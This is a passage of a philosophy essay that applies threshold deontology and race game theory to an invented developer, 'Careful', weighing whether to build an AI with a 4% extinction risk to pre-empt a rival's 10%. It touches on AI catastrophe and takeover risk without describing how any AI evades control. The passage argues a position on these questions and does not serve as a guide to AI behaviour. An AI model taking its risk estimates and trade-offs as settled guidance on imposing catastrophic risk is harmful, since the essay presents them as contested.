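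Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, quotes a later remark in which Nozick says he had not imagined the transition as smooth, and compares it to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden change. This suggests that constraints abruptly stop applying at some point, but not where that point is. It is also hard to see how his theory could allow for such a point. Nozick denied that any larger being suffers twice the harm when two people are harmed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he may be inconsistent in also recognising moral catastrophes. He has to explain why a million deaths can together justify a killing if two cannot.

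Absolutists avoid this problem by allowing no exceptions. Kant wrote "Better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done, and Careful faces a choice close to that one. Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a constraint to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought that such situations lie beyond morality, so that people simply act. Anscombe's and Williams's views are of little help to a developer that has months or years to decide.

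### A number, a ratio or a sliding scale

*Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) quotes a passage in which Nagel suggests that you may kill an innocent person only if about fifty other innocent people would otherwise die. This threshold is clear enough when you would kill one person. But Careful risks killing a great many, and there are two ways to extend the figure of fifty to larger killings.

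Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, distinguish a threshold for the difference between lives saved and lives ended from a threshold for their ratio. Suppose someone may kill one person to save fifty, but not to save fewer. The difference is then 49 and the ratio is fifty to one. A threshold for the difference would permit killing 100 people to save 149, while a threshold for the ratio would require saving 5,000. The paper's experiments suggest that lay people care about the ratio.

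The limit can also rise with the seriousness of the wrong. It takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby, and you may perhaps lie to save a few people, but you may not murder someone to save them.

Whether Careful may build its AI depends on which of these versions we accept. With eight billion people alive, building removes 560 million expected deaths from Rival's AI and adds 320 million from Careful's own. The difference is 240 million, or about 250 million if we avoid counting people's deaths twice where both AIs fail. That is far above Nagel's fifty, and even a threshold of a million, so a threshold for the difference permits Careful to build. But the ratio is only 1.75, so a threshold that requires even two lives saved for each life taken forbids it.

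On a sliding scale, whether Careful passes depends on what makes a wrong more serious. If only the kind of act matters, the limit is the same whether the act endangers one person or everyone, and Careful easily passes. If a wrong becomes more serious in proportion to the deaths it risks, the scale amounts to a required ratio, and Careful probably fails.

But requiring a high ratio can have an absurd consequence. Suppose Rival's AI were certain to kill everyone, and Careful could prevent this by building an AI with a 4% risk of killing everyone. Careful would cause one expected death for every 25 it prevented. A required ratio of fifty to one would forbid Careful from building its AI, and everyone would die. The mistake is to count the deaths of people who would have died anyway. The constraint may still apply to killing them, but their deaths are a poor reason not to attempt a rescue.

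If we count only people who would otherwise have lived, Careful may build in that imaginary case, but the answer in the original case hardly changes. Suppose Rival's improved AI fails only where the original would have failed too, and Careful's fails independently. The chance that building saves everyone is then 7% × 96%, or about 6.7%. This is about 1.9 times the chance that building kills everyone when they would otherwise have lived, which we calculated earlier as 3.6%. In the other 90% or so of cases, building makes no difference to whether people survive.

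The same method shows how dangerous Rival would have to be for the exception to apply. If Rival's original risk is *r*, and Careful's entry still brings it down to 3%, the ratio is

0.96 × (*r* − 0.03) ÷ (0.04 × (1 − *r*)).

The ratio reaches five to one when *r* is about 20%, and fifty to one when *r* is about 69%. So a defender of a ratio can allow Careful to build if *r* is large enough, but 10% is not high enough.

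### Whether a chance of averting a disaster is enough

In the usual examples, disaster is certain unless someone breaks the constraint. Careful can't claim this certainty, because there is a 90% chance that Rival's AI would harm nobody. A defender of thresholds has to decide whether to count deaths averted for certain, expected deaths averted, or the chance of averting a disaster.

Careful is not certain to avert any deaths. Nagel seems to favour a strict view when he says that people should keep absolutist restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". But a view that ignored every uncertain disaster would be too strict. If a bomb has a 50% chance of killing a million people, stopping it surely matters at least as much as saving a thousand people from certain death.

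Counting expected deaths gives the right answer about the bomb, but it allows exceptions too easily when the chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny. Suppose someone thinks that torturing a prisoner has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. By that estimate, the torture would avert 8,000 expected deaths, enough to pass a threshold of 1,000, yet hardly anyone would accept it. The experiments on uncertain rescues described earlier suggest that lay people share this reluctance.

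A rule could instead permit breaking the constraint only when doing so is more likely than not to avert a disaster. Careful fails this test because its chance is 6.7%. But the rule would also forbid breaking the constraint for a 49% chance of saving a billion people, which is no better than ignoring the bomb. It seems more sensible to set the threshold in expected deaths and raise it as the rescue becomes less likely. Careful's 6.7% is much more than a slim hope, but much less than the near-certainty for which philosophers designed the exception.

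The table applies some of these thresholds to Careful. The figures of 1,000 and five to one are only illustrations.

| What the threshold requires | Careful's figure | May Careful build? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 more expected deaths averted than caused | About 250 million | Yes |
| At least five expected deaths averted for each one caused | 1.75, or 1.9 if we count only people who would otherwise live | No |
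| At least 1,000 deaths averted for certain | None | No |
| A better than even chance of averting a disaster | 6.7% | No |

### Why the threshold should be in one place

Alexander asks why a threshold should lie at one point and not another. Ellis develops this objection by arguing that deontologists think killing is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, so there seems to be no common scale on which enough deaths could outweigh it. A vague boundary doesn't help, because saying that killing becomes permissible when somewhere between 50 and 60 lives are at stake is just as arbitrary as saying that it does so at 57. Ellis contrasts this with breaking a speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People can argue sensibly about when that is justified, because the purpose of the speed limit is also to protect life.

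Cook replies that a threshold is a range within which people may either keep the constraint or break it, and that widely shared intuitions show where the range begins and ends. But Ellis had already argued that if everyone agreed on a threshold of fifty and nobody could say why, their agreement would be a mystery and would justify nothing. Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose mathematical functions for deciding when someone may override a constraint. These functions could make a threshold more precise, but someone would still have to defend the numbers in them.

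This objection matters less for Careful than one might expect. The answer would be the same if the required difference were a million instead of fifty, or the required ratio fifty instead of five. A defender mainly has to justify choosing between a difference and a ratio, and there are better arguments about that choice than about whether the number should be 56 or 57.

Cook sets out Alexander's cases about what happens just below a threshold. Suppose the police may torture a terrorist's innocent mother only if this will save at least 100 people, and the terrorist has 99 hostages beside a bomb. The police lure a man in a wheelchair towards the bomb, which brings the number in danger to 100. They then torture the mother, learn where the bomb is and save everyone, including the man. It seems the police could make torture permissible by putting one more person in danger. Cook replies that the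 luring was itself wrong, because the police used the man as a means to torturing someone else.

In another version there are 100 hostages, but soon after the torture begins, the terrorist reveals where one of them is. Only 99 are then in danger, so it seems the police must stop. Cook thinks they are allowed to continue, because the torture as a whole will save 100 people.

A threshold for the difference raises a similar problem in Careful's case, and neither reply solves it. Suppose the two AIs threatened only a town of 1,000 people. Building would lower each person's risk by 3.12 percentage points and so avert about 31 expected deaths on balance, which is too few to pass Nagel's threshold. In a town of 2,000 it would avert about 62, which is enough. Yet each resident faces the same risks in both towns, and nobody has lured anyone anywhere. It is hard to believe that Careful may impose a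 risk on 2,000 people that it may not impose on 1,000. A ratio avoids this result because it is the same in both towns.

### Johnson's defence of exceptions

Critics also say that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism. If enough good can override a constraint, the constraint may be just one more consideration to weigh against others. According to the encyclopedia, which cites the economist Amartya Sen, a sliding-scale version may even give the same answers in every case as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does. Alexander adds that, on this view, people whose sacrifice can save others are expendable once the threshold is reached.

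Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, answers with two examples. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik can stop a bomb that will kill 10,001 people, but only by killing an innocent bystander in whose body someone has placed the detonator. Even if both ought to act, Claudia can do so with excitement and pride, but people would be disturbed if Janik felt the same way. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mixture of guilt and anguish at having done something terrible but necessary. Johnson thinks this shows that the constraint still applies to Janik, although he is permitted to infringe it, and that the bystander has not become a mere resource.

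A consequentialist could also expect Janik to feel remorse, so this doesn't show that the exception is deontological. Johnson's argument that it is relies on the idea that respecting people includes acknowledging everyone a decision affects. Johnson thinks an absolutist who claims to take the 10,001 people into account isn't sincerely acknowledging them, because no number of them could change the decision. The threshold should still be high, because doing harm is much more disrespectful than allowing it. Johnson doubts that any theory will provide an exact threshold, and leaves it to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together.

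This argument supports taking Rival's 10% risk seriously, but it applies only loosely to Careful's case. In Janik's case, the bystander has a claim not to be killed and other people have a claim to be saved, whereas in Careful's case each person has both claims. So acknowledging people in Careful's case can't mean choosing between two groups, and Johnson doesn't say how to weigh two claims that belong to the same person.

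The point about remorse has a more practical use in judging AI developers. A developer that believed its AI had a 4% chance of killing everyone should launch it in Janik's frame of mind. If the developer celebrated the launch as Claudia might celebrate her donation, people would have reason to doubt that it understood what it was doing.

### When the wrong risked is the same catastrophe

Defenders of thresholds had in mind people who do a limited wrong to avert a catastrophe. Janik kills one person and saves thousands, but Careful would risk killing everyone to make it less likely that everyone dies.

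This symmetry is a reason to deny Careful the exception. Extinction can justify breaking a constraint because it is so much worse than most of the wrongs that might avert it. But whatever makes extinction so bad, such as the number of deaths or the loss of all future generations, makes Careful's own risk worse to the same degree. Only the probabilities differ, and four percentage points would compare with seven in the same way if a single life were at stake. One death is not enough to trigger the exception. So if the constraint would forbid Careful to endanger one person on those terms, raising the stakes to eight billion lives on both sides does not seem to make it permissible.

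Careful could reply that a 10% chance of extinction meets the threshold for lifting the constraint, and that once the constraint is lifted, only the total risk matters. On this view, Careful should build because 6.9% is lower than 10%, and it is irrelevant that its own AI might cause the same disaster.

An example involving a natural disaster gives this reply some support. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of destroying all human life. A mission to deflect it would reduce that chance to 3%, but would carry an independent 4% chance of killing everyone. Launching the mission and not launching it both risk the same catastrophe, yet it seems clear that a space agency may launch it if there is no safer option.

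But the size of the disaster may not explain why the mission is acceptable. Suppose the asteroid threatened only the northern hemisphere and the mission endangered only the southern. Billions of lives would still be at stake, but it would be much less obvious that the agency may go ahead. Burri examines a similar real decision from the Second World War, in which redirecting enemy bombs would have put some people in more danger and others in less. She treats it as a possible exception to people's rights that needs its own justification. By contrast, the bystander who could use a bomb to stop a trolley seemed free to do so when this made the same five people safer, although no catastrophe was at stake. Careful's best defence is therefore that it makes each person safer, and the appeal to catastrophe adds little to that.

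The reply also assumes that plain consequentialism applies above the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is unclear, because people might still have to give extra weight to what they do themselves. If so, Careful's four points could count for more than Rival's seven, and even a lower total may not be enough.

Even if only the total matters, Careful must consider alternatives before building. Suppose one of Rival's engineers could break a confidentiality agreement to warn a government that Rival's AI was dangerous. That would be a small wrong with some chance of averting a catastrophe, which is what the exception was meant to allow. If the warning would reduce the danger at least as much as building would, Careful has no reason to choose building, which might itself kill everyone.

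### Who may judge that the threshold has been passed

Janik has to decide alone because the bomb is about to go off, whereas Careful has time to let others check its reasoning. It also has good reason to do so. If Rival's risk falls to 3% as planned, building lowers the total risk only if Careful's own risk is below about 7.2%, so Careful would make everyone less safe if it had underestimated its own risk by a factor of two.

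The danger of a mistake also grows with the number of developers who may judge for themselves whether the exception applies to them. Suppose ten developers do so, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it does. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and one developer's mistake can endanger everyone even if most of the others are cautious.

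Ellis thinks people should address the problem of arbitrariness by modelling moral requirements on the law, where legislators often choose an arbitrary point within a range that is sensible given the law's purpose. On this approach, governments could decide in advance how dangerous a rival must be before another developer may respond by building, and what evidence that developer must produce. The threshold would still be partly arbitrary, but Careful could not adjust it to suit its own plans.

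No government represents all eight billion people, however, and one that wanted its own country's developers to win might set too low a standard. Governments might also refuse to decide. If Careful then has to judge for itself, Nagel's phrase "extremely certain" is more useful as a standard for how strong the evidence must be than for how likely the disaster must be. A person can be sure that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six without being sure how it will land. Careful would need something like that confidence in its own 4% figure, its 10% estimate for Rival and its prediction of how Rival will respond.

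## The argument for building first because others will build anyway

Careful's case depends on predictions about other developers as well as on a moral claim. In full, the argument is:

1. If Careful does not build dangerous AI, others will.
2. Their AI will be more dangerous than Careful's.
3. If Careful builds, the total risk will be lower.
4. Lowering the total risk justifies the risk that Careful itself imposes.

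Therefore, Careful may build.

The first three premises are true given the invented figures for Careful and Rival, but in real life they are predictions, and someone could reject any of them without having a view about constraints. The third premise, that building lowers the total risk, doesn't follow from the first two. Even if Rival is certain to build and is far more reckless than Careful, Careful's AI may only add to the danger. Someone who accepts an agent-relative constraint can grant all three predictions and still deny that lowering the total risk is enough to justify building.

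### George the chemist

Bernard Williams discusses a similar argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. He hears of a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, it will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this reasoning ignores the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, and that George would have to set aside one of his deepest convictions because of what somebody else would do.

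The laboratory has only one post, so George keeps the keener chemist out by taking it. Careful doesn't take Rival's place in this way. Careful's position would be more like George's if the laboratory were hiring both men and George could only hope that his colleague would pick up his habits.

Williams's point about conviction also helps Careful's critics only to a limited extent. A developer whose deepest commitment is to preventing an AI catastrophe might feel that staying out would betray that commitment. The people whom its AI endangers need an objection that doesn't depend on what the developer cares about.

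Jonathan Glover examines the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), also using the example of a weapons scientist. Glover thinks outcomes matter most, so he does not dismiss the excuse. He rejects, as an absolute rule, the principle he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn that evil may come into the world, but not through me. But he argues that people who use the excuse tend to overlook the indirect effects of their actions, such as the example they set. These effects could be large in Careful's case, because its entry might attract investors and engineers to the field, or persuade governments that responsible people consider the risk acceptable.

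### Carlsmith and the debate about Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he took a job at Anthropic in November 2025, although he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology it is building will destroy humanity's future. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), given how little anyone knows about making it safe. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it anyway. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and he supports efforts to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand it much better. Even so, he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of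 the race.

Someone can, without contradiction, want a law that would stop every company, including their own, and think that stopping alone would do little good. But if Anthropic's work violates an agent-relative constraint, the lack of such a law doesn't make the work permissible.

In a footnote, Carlsmith discusses working for an organisation that does more harm than good. He writes that even if joining would have good results, whether it is permissible on deontological grounds is a further question. He has a fairly strong intuition that it is permissible for some of the safety researchers he knows, but he does not try to settle the matter. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. A safety researcher's position is also easier to defend than the company's, because the researcher can make safer an AI that others would have built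 anyway, whereas the company is responsible for building it.

In online arguments about whether Anthropic should stop building AI, some critics say that continuing is plainly wrong. One argues that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to work. A defender of plans like Anthropic's replies that Bob would live if nobody attacked him, whereas people may die from AI even if Anthropic does nothing, so we have to compare what happens if Anthropic acts with what happens if it doesn't.

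The example of Bob is convincing partly because a murderer wants him dead, and partly because another attempt on his life adds to his danger. It is therefore a good objection to a developer that merely adds its own risk to everyone else's, but a weaker one to a developer that makes people safer, as the earlier case of the bomb that stops a trolley suggests.

The same critic also defends a firm rule against building such machines on the grounds that following it leads to better results. People are bad at predicting the distant effects of their actions, so they do better overall if they refuse to lie, steal or gamble with everyone's lives, even when an exception looks worthwhile. This defence does not need an agent-relative constraint, because the rule is meant to reduce the total number of disasters. The defender answers that such rules developed in situations where doing nothing is usually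 safe, and may work badly where doing nothing leaves a large risk in place.

The defender and the critic also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. The defender expects the other companies to carry on much as before. The critic thinks that if a company gave up a business worth billions because of the danger of extinction, the public and its competitors' staff would take the danger more seriously.

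### Whether others will build whatever Careful does

Careful's argument depends on the assumption that Careful could not reduce Rival's 10% risk by staying out. This is a stronger claim than that somebody will build dangerous AI eventually, which may be true.

Carlsmith gives one reason to accept this. The race might look like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. On some theories of rational choice, people in this situation should follow the policy they would want everyone who reasons like them to adopt, which means holding back. He replies that some developers seem unwilling to hold back even as part of a joint agreement, so Anthropic's restraint would not bring about theirs.

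In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race is not inevitable. They focus mainly on countries racing to build AGI, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work, but they think their arguments also undermine the moral case for racing. They start from payoffs that represent the case for racing, then lower the payoff when both sides race, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff from racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

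| | Neither races | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs on the case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Payoffs after both changes | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

With the first set of payoffs, racing is better whatever the other side does. With the revised payoffs, racing is still better if the other side races, but no better than holding back if the other side holds back. So the argument for holding back also depends on the claim that holding back makes the other side less likely to race. If we take the revised payoffs literally, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against, holding back is better only if it cuts the chance that the other side races by more than a third.

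They give two reasons to expect some such effect. Racing can convince the other side that it has to race too, and a country that is not racing can still discourage its opponent from racing, for example through deterrence or enforceable agreements. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race no matter what, because they think such an opponent is unrealistic.

The same point applies to Careful. Suppose Rival is only 60% likely to build if Careful stays out, but certain to build if Careful does. The total risk is then 6% if Careful stays out and 6.9% if Careful builds, even if Rival copies every precaution. Building lowers the total risk only if Rival would be more than about 69% likely to build if Careful stayed out.

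### Evidence about China

American developers often name China as the rival that will build anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the two countries are already racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its export limits on advanced chips, which suggests it hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall et al. warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

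But they also provide evidence that somebody may build recklessly. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. They expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. So the claim that some reckless developer will build one day is more plausible than the claim that China is racing now, but it gives Careful much less reason to hurry.

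The two governments have also shown they can talk about the dangers of AI. Their officials did so in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

These talks are evidence that a race between the two countries is not inevitable. They are much weaker evidence that Rival would not build, because neither a dialogue nor an agreement about nuclear weapons stops a company from building. If Rival and Careful are in the same country, their government's rules matter more than any summit.

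### A model in which the cost of catastrophe cancels out

It might seem that developers would hold back if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that they would not. Two developers are deciding when to launch, and the game ends when one of them does. Let *V* be the value of a safe AI to whoever launches it, *π* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of building it, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each developer. In the simplest version, the developer that doesn't launch gets none of the benefit. The expected payoffs are then:

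- for the developer that launches first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other developer, −(1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines contain the same term for the catastrophe, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that *π* is 0.9, *I* is 9 and *D* is 900. Each developer would rather launch first than let the other do so if *V* is above 10. But it would rather launch than have nobody launch only if *V* is above (9 + 90) ÷ 0.9, or 110. If *V* is between 10 and 110, both developers race to launch something that each expects to leave it worse off than if nobody launched. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it gets wider as *D* increases.

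The catastrophe cancels out only because the model assumes that if one developer waits, the other launches an equally dangerous AI. If waiting might mean nobody launches, it would avoid some of the danger, and *D* would affect the choice. So the model shows what follows if developers believe that others will build anyway, but it does not show that this belief is true. Tan reports that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), where the players can still choose whether to start a race, mutual cooperation is a stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

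The game ends with the first launch, so a developer that goes first also prevents its rival from launching at all. Careful needs evidence that its own launch would have a similar effect.

### Whether Careful is really the safer developer

The catastrophe matters to the calculation again when a developer thinks its AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Going first then has an extra value, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If Careful's AI is 96% likely to be safe and Rival's 90%, and *D* is still 900, the premium is 54. That is six times the cost of building, so Careful would want to launch first even if its AI were worth nothing.

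In this version, the developers that worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least have the strongest incentive to hurry. Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part in the race by claiming in some form to be safer than the alternatives. At most one of the three can be safer than the other two, though all may be sincere.

A developer that is wrong about its own risk can therefore make the same argument as Careful. Suppose Careful and Rival each believe that their own AI has a 4% risk and the other's has a 10% risk. Each can then use the argument to justify launching. If both AIs really have a 10% risk and both developers launch, the total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

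A smaller mistake about Rival would defeat Careful's argument. If Rival's AI would have had a 6% risk instead of 10%, Careful's entry would raise the total risk to 6.9%, even if it brought Rival's risk down to 3%. Rival's AI would still have been more dangerous than Careful's, but not by enough to justify Careful's building one.

### How likely Rival must be to change

As we saw, if Rival will either copy Careful's precautions or change nothing, building lowers the expected total only if Rival is more than about 54% likely to copy them. If *q* is the chance that it does, the condition is

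6.88*q* + 13.6(1 − *q*) < 10.

This simplifies to 6.72*q* > 3.6, which gives the 54%. The table shows how this threshold changes with other assumptions about Rival, still with a 15% risk if Rival is hurried.

| If Careful builds, Rival will either | Total if Careful stays out | Total in the better case | Total in the worse case | Chance of the better case must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop or change nothing | 10% | 4% | 13.6% | 38% |
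| copy the precautions or change nothing | 10% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 54% |
| copy the precautions or hurry | 10% | 6.9% | 18.4% | 73% |
| copy the precautions or change nothing, but would have been only 80% likely to build without Careful | 8% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 83% |

A developer could easily believe it would probably be a good influence and still fail most of these tests. For example, it might think Rival was 60% likely to copy its precautions. Building would then lower the expected total only if Rival was sure to build anyway and would not hurry in response.

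A launch may also fail to keep Rival behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that competitors can catch up by training their models on a leader's outputs. Rival might then acquire Careful's abilities without being as cautious.

### How people behave in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about how competitors react to each other. It analysed the choices of 338 people who were matched in pairs to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance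 of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players won half of it each.

A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

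The clearest pattern was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal.

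If developers behave like these players, Rival is more likely to hurry if Careful cuts corners to launch first than if Careful is visibly cautious. The most important difference from Careful's case is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Players also earned twice as much per round when both chose Unsafe as when both chose Safe. And nobody could stay out of the race, so the results can't show whether one company's withdrawal would encourage others to withdraw.

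### Which objections need an agent-relative constraint

Someone who cares only about the total risk can make all the objections to Careful's predictions. Rival might not build, might be less dangerous than Careful thinks, or might react to Careful's entry by hurrying. Such a person can also object that publishing the precautions or campaigning for regulation would reduce the risk more than building would. They can even support a firm rule against building, if they think developers who judge their own cases will make too many mistakes.

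However, if Careful's predictions are right and it has no safer option, an agent-neutral rule against imposing risk requires it to build. The objection that Careful must not impose a 4% risk itself, even to remove a larger one, depends on the constraint being agent-relative.

Careful's failure to ask for consent counts against building only if Careful has a duty of its own not to endanger people without their agreement, a duty that holds even when someone else would endanger them more. Rival hasn't asked for consent either. If everyone instead shares the aim that people face less risk they have not agreed to, Careful serves that aim by building, because doing so lowers the total amount of such risk.

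Building is also harder to justify under a constraint if Careful is unsure how Rival will respond. If Rival copies the precautions with probability *q*, Careful can expect to remove only 7*q* percentage points of Rival's risk. The multiplying rule then forbids Careful to build when 4*w* exceeds 7*q*, where *w* is the weight of an agent's own killings. If *w* is 1.5, for example, Careful may build only if *q* is at least about 86%.
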